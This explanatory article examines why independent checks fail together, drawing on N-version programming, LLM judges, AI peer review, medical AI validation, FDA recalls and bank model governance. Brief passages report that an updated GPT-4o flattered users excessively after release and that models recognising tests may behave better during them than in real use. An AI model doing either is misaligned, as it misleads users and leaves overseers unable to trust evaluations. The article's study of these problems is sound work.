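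Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Programmers at the two universities made some of the same mistakes, and the student with the most experience of this kind of programming shared several faults with others.

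Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and they wrote that running several versions might still be worthwhile, though less so than the independence calculation implied. Some supporters of the method still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing the work inaccurately. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how and where people develop the software would do little to reduce shared faults.

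Coding agents have since made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents running 23 different models and had them write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Over a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the programming language made little difference. Shape of Code reports 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs alone and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs, which suggests that the same inputs caused failures in all three languages.

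Voting among three programs still helped a great deal. The average single program failed 387 times in the million runs, and the average trio failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. But anyone who had assumed the programs would fail independently would have badly overestimated the protection.

The two teams disagree about the cause. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from a defect in the specification, which earlier users had helped to correct. Ron and colleagues trace many of theirs to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the same specification. If they are right, some shared errors come from the common definition of what counts as correct. In the invented hospital, for example, the silent trial and the monthly review both compare the model's scores with the diagnosis in the patient's record, so neither can reveal a sepsis case that no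 doctor diagnosed.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that when the required failure rate is very low, experiments cannot justify the assumption that checks fail independently. Joint failures would be so rare that observing enough of them would take about as long as testing the complete system directly.

### AI models as checkers

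Many organisations now use one language model to check another because models are cheap and fast. They often pick a model from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used public leaderboard results to measure how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) independently found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If a model used as a judge shares another model's wrong answer,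 it will mark that answer as correct. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, judges consistently overrated models that were less accurate than themselves.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. To express how much the judges overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

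effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no panel could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are arguable. The correlation is not unusual, though. The errors in the earlier table, 90% easy and 10% hard, produce the same correlation.

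Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while Chen's estimate from the pairwise correlations was only about 2.1%. A system that chooses among the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, cannot be right on those 17. Two sets of models can have identical accuracy and identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often they all fail together, so the only safe way to learn that rate is to count the shared failures. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

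Does choosing a checker from another model family help? Gorbett and colleagues measured this on 15 models whose weights are public. For two checkers with the same miss rate p, their formula reduces to

joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Suppose both checkers miss 20% of false claims. The formula then gives a joint miss rate of 9.8% at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower one. Keeping the higher correlation but cutting each miss rate to 15% would bring it down to 6.8%. The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller still. Joint misses fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A buyer choosing between a more accurate checker and one with a different brand name should usually take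 the more accurate one.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, an operator asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, so if both models answer yes to both, they must share an error. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models are consistently wrong, answering that 61 is larger than 72 and not smaller.

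### Looking for planted errors

Checkers can complement each other more when reviewing a long document than when judging a single claim, because one can notice errors that another missed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. Running the same model again found no more errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

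That gain is large, but far smaller than it would be if the systems missed errors independently. Multiplying the miss rates of the eleven systems that Litvak ranks gives a joint miss rate of about 1 in 6,500, but the actual rate was 7 in 100. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A twelfth model of the same sort might well miss it too. A clerk with a list of statements that every paper must contain could find the gap without understanding the research, which is the kind of difference in method that Littlewood and Miller had in mind.

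Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, provide more direct evidence that method matters. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve AI reviewers. On the astrophysics papers, they compared which errors six of the reviewers caught and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. Two of the strongest reviewers overlapped much less on false citations and numerical errors. Their correlation was about 0.04 on each, close to independence, though there were only 45 errors of each kind. One of the two, Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, always fetches and reads the cited papers, and it was the best at finding false citations. The other, Claude Code, is an agent that wrote short programs to recompute the figures, and it was the best at finding numerical errors.

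Even a real difference in method may help only in some fields. Skepthical found 47% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the other models had learned enough of that literature to spot many of the false citations without looking anything up.

### The price of another approval

Litvak did not measure false positives, which are comments that object to something correct. A journal would need to know how common these were, as well as how many of the planted errors the systems found together, which was 93. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, counting duplicates. The best system made 512 of those comments and found 71 of the planted errors. To find the other 22, an editor would have had to read more than 3,000 further comments. Some of these were repeats, some were probably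 about genuine flaws in the original papers, and an unknown number were wrong.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in the 1980s, in a model of organisations whose members make mistakes. They compared what they called hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every reviewer in a series approves it, with polyarchies, where one approval is enough. Suppose that each reviewer of AI releases passes 20% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones, and that the reviewers judge independently. A hierarchy of three reviewers passes 0.2³ = 0.8% of the bad releases and 0.9³ = 73% of the good ones. A polyarchy of three passes 49% of the bad releases and 99.9% of the good ones.

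How many reviewers to have depends on what the mistakes cost and how common bad releases are. Here are the results for 1,000 proposed releases, of which 100 are bad:

| Reviewers in series | Bad releases that pass | Good releases blocked | Further good releases blocked for each further bad one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 171 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 244 | 23 |

The third reviewer is worthwhile only if letting one bad release through does more harm than blocking 23 good ones. That could be true of a model that doses insulin, but it is unlikely for one that sorts holiday photographs. Blocking a good release does less harm if reviewers send doubtful releases back for repair instead of rejecting them, since the developer then loses weeks rather than the whole product.

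Reviewers who tend to miss the same errors stop fewer bad releases together than reviewers whose mistakes are independent. Suppose a fifth of the bad releases look so good that each reviewer passes them 80% of the time, and each passes the others 5% of the time. Each reviewer still passes 20% of bad releases on average, but three in a row now pass about 10% instead of 0.8%. Reviewers who tend to object to the same good releases also block fewer of them in total than the table shows. All these figures assume that no reviewer is less careful because another comes next.

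Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most of their systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about clean papers were clearly false. The false share was much higher for complaints about mathematics, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Asking for more scrutiny could also produce more false alarms. When they gave GPT-5.5 a short list of the kinds of error to look for, it found 69% of the planted errors in astrophysics, up from 61%, but the false share of its complaints about clean papers rose from 9% to 17%.

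An organisation can use a second checker to remove false alarms instead of finding more errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 look for mistakes in published AI papers, then had GPT-5 review each complaint and discard those that seemed wrong. In a sample of papers, human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 remaining complaints (83%). In a separate test with 90 planted errors, the two checkers together found 60%. This arrangement saves the experts' time because they see only the complaints that both checkers accept. However, the second checker can't recover errors that the first missed, and it loses a real error whenever it wrongly dismisses a complaint.

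## Testing before release

Testing before release can catch errors before anyone relies on the model's output. A careful programme tests the same model at least twice. The developer tests whether it works on the kind of data it learned from. The deployer, the organisation that will use the model, tests whether it works on its own patients or customers, with its own equipment and staff. The developer usually can't run the second test because it has never seen most deployers' data. The most detailed evidence on how much the two results can differ comes from medicine.

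### Tests on stored records

A team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children took one model through most of a full test programme and published the failures too. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. The other kidneys get better on their own, so a reliable prediction could spare children some painful tests.

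The team first tested the model on a random 20% of its records, which it had kept out of training. This kind of test exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The kidney model scored 0.90.

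A held-out test can't reveal a fault that the training and test records share. If a clinic mislabelled scans in both sets, the test counts the model as correct when it reproduces the wrong labels. The test can also overstate a model's accuracy if scans of the same child end up in both sets, so developers should keep all of a patient's records in one set.

To check whether their model did poorly in some groups despite a good average, Kwong and colleagues broke down the final version's results by sex, side of the swelling, make of ultrasound machine and postal code. The model flagged at least 95% of the obstructed kidneys in every group that had any. It was less accurate on kidneys without an obstruction, correctly clearing just 48% of them where only the left kidney was swollen.

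Such a breakdown can rule out less when a group is small. The model found all six obstructed kidneys among the girls, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, its true miss rate for girls could still be as high as 39%. A breakdown also shows only the differences that someone thought to look for. In the invented hospital, results by age and sex might have looked fine while the model failed patients on beta-blockers.

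External validation tests a model on data from another place or period, which can reveal that the model depends on one hospital's scanners, patients or record-keeping. But a good result at a second hospital doesn't guarantee one at a third. Researchers also usually clean stored records before using them, which can hide problems that live data would cause.

Ordinary samples also contain few difficult cases, so testers look for them. In a stress test, they give the model inputs chosen to be difficult. For AI that reads scans of bones and joints, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* suggests images badly distorted by metal and anatomy unlike anything in the training data. In red teaming, people try to provoke failures, for instance by talking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. Both methods can show that a failure is possible, but not how common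 it will be in ordinary use. A red team that finds no failures may have lacked skill or time.

### Silent trials and fixed thresholds

From August to December 2020, the Toronto team ran a silent trial of its model on new patients. The AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The model flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although only 136 were.

The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84 without information about age or side. A held-out test could not have found this fault, because the held-out images were JPEGs too.

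The team had used the silent trial to repair the model, so it could no longer test the model independently on those patients. The team then retrained the model on the combined old and new data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.92.

A silent trial catches faults in the live data feed and shows how a model performs on the deployer's current cases. It can't show what people will do with the outputs, such as ignoring a correct warning or trusting a wrong one, because nobody sees them during the trial. It also misses any error that isn't captured in the outcome record. Silent trials are hard to run once staff depend on a model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, wanted to test two models silently side by side, but the hospitals already relied on the models' alerts for patient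 care.

Hospitals can use the results of a silent trial to configure a system as well as to judge it. One UK evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid a model's outputs from radiologists and used the findings to choose the model's settings and prepare the formal safety documents. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that researchers differ widely in what they call a silent trial and how they report one, and that there is no formal guidance. The leader of a project drafting such guidance wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

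Testers should fix thresholds, such as the score at which the model raises an alert, before they see the results. Kwong and colleagues chose their alert threshold on data separate from the final test cases. They aimed to catch 90% of obstructions because their clinicians considered a missed obstruction especially harmful. If they had tried many thresholds on the test cases and reported the best, part of the model's apparent advantage would have been luck.

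The other threshold is the pass mark for the whole test. The invented hospital's committee might decide in advance to reject any model that catches less than 70% of sepsis cases or sends more than eight pages for each case it catches. Without that decision, a committee that has already paid for the model could see a result of 55% and decide that it is enough. A fixed pass mark makes a bad result harder to excuse, although it finds no errors itself and a badly chosen one can let a poor model through.

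### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had built and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

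In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores, calculated every 15 minutes during 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, with which patients developed sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, but only about 12% of them had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all cases.

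Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at about the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

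Follow-up research at Michigan tested this explanation more directly by using only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. On that data, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). An alert about a patient whom the doctor is already treating for sepsis can be accurate without catching an error, so any test that counts it as a success will overrate the model.

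Epic's other models did not all disappoint. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the outside tests published up to August 2025:

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside tests, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
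| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model performed about as well elsewhere as Epic had reported. But even a pooled figure is a poor guide to how well a model will work at a particular hospital. In one set of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which a hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it in live use at four US health systems, on 227,091 patient encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. This time the results supported Epic's reported figures, which were 0.83 to 0.86. All four health systems had retrained the model first, so the results don't show how well it works without retraining.

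Each site still had to set its own alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of patients with alerts did not have sepsis.

Measured performance also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. In their main results, Wong and colleagues assessed each hospital stay as a whole, so an alert counted as correct if sepsis followed at any later time. When they tested whether each individual score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the AUROC at Michigan fell from 0.82 to 0.75. The second figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside now.

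A group of hospitals around Boston ran its own silent trial of the second version before deciding whether to use it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the model's predictions for 198,494 encounters with three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. Accuracy fell little or not at all when they excluded scores from after doctors had ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But excluding scores from after the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under the definition on which the model was trained. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore still come from doctors already suspecting it. Dutta and colleagues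 also caution that good results in a silent trial don't necessarily mean that patients will benefit.

The 2021 study shows the value of external validation and the drawback of doing it late. By then, hundreds of hospitals had already installed the model and encountered errors. Even after Epic had a better version, many customers were slow to switch. In August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

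### How many hospitals test

Even a good test covers few models if most hospitals skip it. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed survey answers from 2,562 US hospitals, about three quarters of which used machine learning or similar predictive models in their record systems. Among the hospitals using these models, the share that had checked the accuracy of all or most of them rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that had checked for bias, meaning worse results for some groups of patients, rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated or monitored their models after installing them.

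These figures probably make testing look more thorough than it is. The survey recorded whether a hospital had evaluated its models, so a six-month silent trial and a quick look at a few dozen records could both count. Hospitals described their own practices, usually through their chief information officer, and some officers seem to know little about the models their hospitals use. The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to answer. Huang and colleagues gave more weight to the ones that did, but this can't correct for differences the data don't record.

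Published research suggests that developers skip steps as well. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, found 56 models that researchers had described putting into clinical use. Only 27% had been through external validation. For 32%, the developers had checked calibration, meaning whether about one in five of the patients given a 20% risk develop the condition. A model with a good AUROC still needs this check, because it can rank patients well and still exaggerate everyone's risk.

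### What recalls say about testing

If testing before release prevents errors, products that skipped it should cause more problems later, and recalls are one measure of those problems. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require manufacturers to test them on new patients.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 79 recalls, or 43%, came within a year of clearance. The 43% could be inflated, because recently cleared devices have had time only for early recalls. Using a method that allows for short follow-up,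 Lee and colleagues estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year and 8.2% within five years. By that estimate, roughly two fifths of the first recalls in the five years after clearance still came in the first year.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the period of clearance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This association doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls. Manufacturers chose which devices to validate, and those devices may differ from the others in other ways, such as how hard their task is. Lee and colleagues also relied on public summaries, so some of the "unvalidated" devices may have had unreported tests.

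A second count covered 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were an estimated 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.84 to 3.52. The risk of recall for devices with missing information could therefore be slightly lower, the same, or more than three times as high. With only 43 recalls, a precise estimate was unlikely. The two counts cover many of the same devices, so they are not independent evidence.

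A recall is also a poor measure of how many errors a device makes. It means that testing before release missed a fault, someone later noticed it, and the manufacturer acted. A device with no recalls may be safe, or nobody may be checking it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the first count but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch too fast. Another possibility is that their devices have more users who might report a fault. Correction after release was also often slow. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

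### General-purpose models and the gap between test and use

A sepsis model has one task, and developers can eventually check its answer for each patient. A chatbot may be asked for legal advice, computer code or comfort, so its developer can't test everything users will ask. Developers therefore write prompts aimed at the risks they know about. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) say in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that such prompts can be "narrow, unrepresentative, or recognizable as tests". OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, did well in most of its tests but flattered users excessively after release.

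OpenAI has since tried a method closer to a silent trial. Its researchers took users' real conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use and compared the two rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they did this for four models in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

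*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* reports that the simulation for GPT-5.4 predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Forecasts based on deliberately challenging prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Challenging prompts are still useful because they can uncover a dangerous failure that ordinary conversations would almost never trigger.

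Predicting the size of a change was harder. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed a lot, the simulation's estimate was closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate was. The simulation was also more accurate than the challenging prompts in all four cases where the researchers compared them. These are small samples, and the company was testing its own method on its own models. Replaying old conversations also can't show how users will respond to the new model's answers, or what they will ask once it can do more.

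Models that can tell they are being tested may also behave better during tests than in real use. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of whether models behave as intended. Researchers can look for signs of it in a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that such signs were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in traditional tests of this kind than in real use. In the replayed conversations, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

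The developers of another model, Beam, make the same comparison to judge how far they can trust their own tests. A high rate of remarks about being tested suggests that a test is unrealistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate is weaker evidence that the test is realistic.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between models that suspect a test because of the task and those that suspect one because of the surroundings. If a strange request makes a model suspicious, the same request from a real user would probably do so too, so the test result may still be a fair guide. If the giveaway exists only in the test, such as an obviously fake set of files, the model may behave differently in real use. To tell these cases apart, the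 institute collected records of its staff using a coding agent for real work, so that it could compare the same kinds of task in real and artificial surroundings.

Agents are the hardest systems to test realistically, because what they do depends on files, websites and other programs that keep changing. OpenAI's researchers can't rerun an old task on a customer's live database, so they have a second model imitate the tools' responses, using the record of the original task and, where possible, a copy of the code from the same date. If the imitation is wrong, the agent may make mistakes in the test that it wouldn't make in real use, or avoid mistakes that it would make.

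## Review boards, independent challenge and the decision to release

A test can reveal that a model is bad, but somebody still has to keep the model out of use. The Toronto team could do this easily when its kidney model failed, because the people who ran the silent trial also controlled the model. In larger organisations, one group tests the product and another wants to launch it, so they need a release gate, where a named person or body can block the deployment. The catch rate depends on both detecting errors in testing and acting on them at the gate.

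How well a gate works depends on who may block a release, what evidence they see, who can overrule them and what they write down. Suppose the committee refuses the invented hospital's sepsis model because it missed the pass mark in the silent trial, but the chief executive has already signed the contract and wants the model anyway. If the chief executive can reverse the refusal with a phone call, the committee is only advisory. A rule that the chief executive must write down the reasons and report them to the hospital's board would still allow the reversal, but an investigator could later find out who accepted the risk and what they knew.

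Some power to overrule the committee is reasonable, since committees make mistakes and patients can die when a good model is delayed. Good records also let the hospital compare approvals with later results and learn how many bad models the committee approved. Refusals are harder to assess because a refused model has no later results, though the hospital could leave it running silently for a few more months to check the decision.

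### Effective challenge at banks

Banking has the longest experience of reviewing models this way. Banks use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or how much a portfolio could lose in a day. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on validating models in 2000. The Federal Reserve and the OCC then issued the much fuller *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter.

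The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve and OCC's guidance on bank models is effective challenge, which means critical review by informed people with the independence and authority to force changes. This requires incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they work separately from the developers and their pay reflects the quality of their reviews. They need technical skill and knowledge of the business. They also need enough authority, standing and support from senior managers to get problems fixed. A bank can show that its reviewers have influence by pointing to models it changed because of a review. A record with no such changes could mean either that every model was good or that the reviewers were ignored.

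People who use a model can also challenge it, but the two agencies warned that users are less likely to question results that favour them. A loan officer on commission, for instance, will probably complain sooner about a model that rejects good borrowers than about one that accepts bad ones.

Banks use independent validators to check their models. Validators should generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result. They judge whether the design, data and assumptions make sense, and monitor whether the model still works as customers and markets change. They also compare its outputs with what actually happened, for example through back-testing, which checks forecasts against data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If the validators find serious faults before the model is first used, the bank should keep it out of use or tightly restrict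 it until the faults are fixed, and reject it if they are too severe to fix. Staff who control model risk may grant temporary exceptions, but with safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on use in the meantime.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. If the vendor refuses to reveal its code, the bank has to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the outputs with those of other models. A hospital that buys a sepsis model is in a similar position.

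Banks should also keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry describes the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions or exceptions, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. The inventory matters because nobody can validate a model they don't know about. Some of the hospitals that Huang and colleagues surveyed didn't know who had developed their models. An inventory can also show that several models depend on the same data or assumptions, and so might fail together.

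There is little evidence on whether any of this has reduced losses. The agencies based the guidance on supervisory and industry experience and did not estimate the losses that validation prevents. They also issued it to all the banks they supervised at once, which left no obvious comparison group. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance only in 2017, so a researcher could in principle compare banks that came under it early with those that came under it late. But banks with different supervisors also differ in size and business, and their losses depend on much besides models. Banking does show that a whole industry can organise independent validation, and it offers a detailed account of how to do so, but the number of errors that validators catch is unknown.

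### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter numbered SR 26-2, explains that they wanted to fit the work more closely to each bank's risks and size. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is shorter and much less prescriptive:

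| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Reviewers | Generally separate from developers and users, with no stake in the verdict | Independent enough to stay objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Use before validation | Possible when data are lacking, for example, with other controls | Possible for an urgent business need, for example, with suitable controls |
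| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Supervisors will not criticise banks solely for ignoring the new guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, attributes the change partly to complaints that people were applying the old guidance more rigidly than the regulators had intended, especially at small banks. The complaint is fair if a bank with a handful of simple models was paying for a full validation of each one every year. There is also a good case for putting rigour before structure, because a skilled colleague in the same department who objects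 is more useful than a separate department that approves everything. Even in 2011 the regulators wrote that independence "is not an end in itself".

An examiner can check from an organisation chart whether reviewers report to the developers' boss, while judging the rigour of a review takes time and expertise. The allowance for urgent business needs is also risky, because reviewers are under the most pressure to approve a model when it is needed urgently. The regulators expect closer attention to the model's limitations in such cases, but they no longer mention a deadline for finishing the validation.

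The exclusion of newer AI matters most for the errors that chatbots and agents make. The guidance still covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, provided it isn't generative or agentic, but if a chatbot tells customers the wrong overdraft fee, the bank has to choose controls under its general risk practices. The regulators' stated reason for the exclusion is that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". Chatbots also fit the guidance poorly because they mostly produce text, whereas the guidance concerns models that produce quantitative estimates, which validators can compare with outcomes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds.

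### The three lines at an AI company

Many banks also divide risk control into three lines. The first runs the business and manages its risks, the second oversees those risks, and the third, internal audit, checks the other two lines. The arrangement spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out who would belong to each line at a company that develops AI.

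The first line would be the researchers and product managers who build the systems, with one executive, such as the chief technology officer, holding final responsibility. The second would be the risk, legal and compliance teams, which advise the first line and question its decisions. The third would be the internal auditors, who would report to the board of directors instead of to management. If a research lead thought a new model was ready for release, the risk team might object that nobody had tested whether it helps with cyberattacks. The auditors would examine how the company chooses its tests and settles such objections, and might tell the board that the whole method is unsound. The board could then block the release, which the auditors couldn't do themselves.

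"Internal audit" here means a permanent department with this job. Other writers use the term for any audit by a company's own staff.

Directors from outside the company work part-time and learn most of what they know about it from the executives they are supposed to oversee. A chief risk officer can tell them how large a risk is, but Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that they also need someone independent to tell them how far to trust that report. The people who test a model are often the people who built it, and they want to see it released. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards prove inadequate, but a pause would be so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Internal auditors could sit in on discussions about the safeguards, interview staff and read the documents. In Schuett's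 view, leading developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't appear to have an internal audit function, though big technology companies did.

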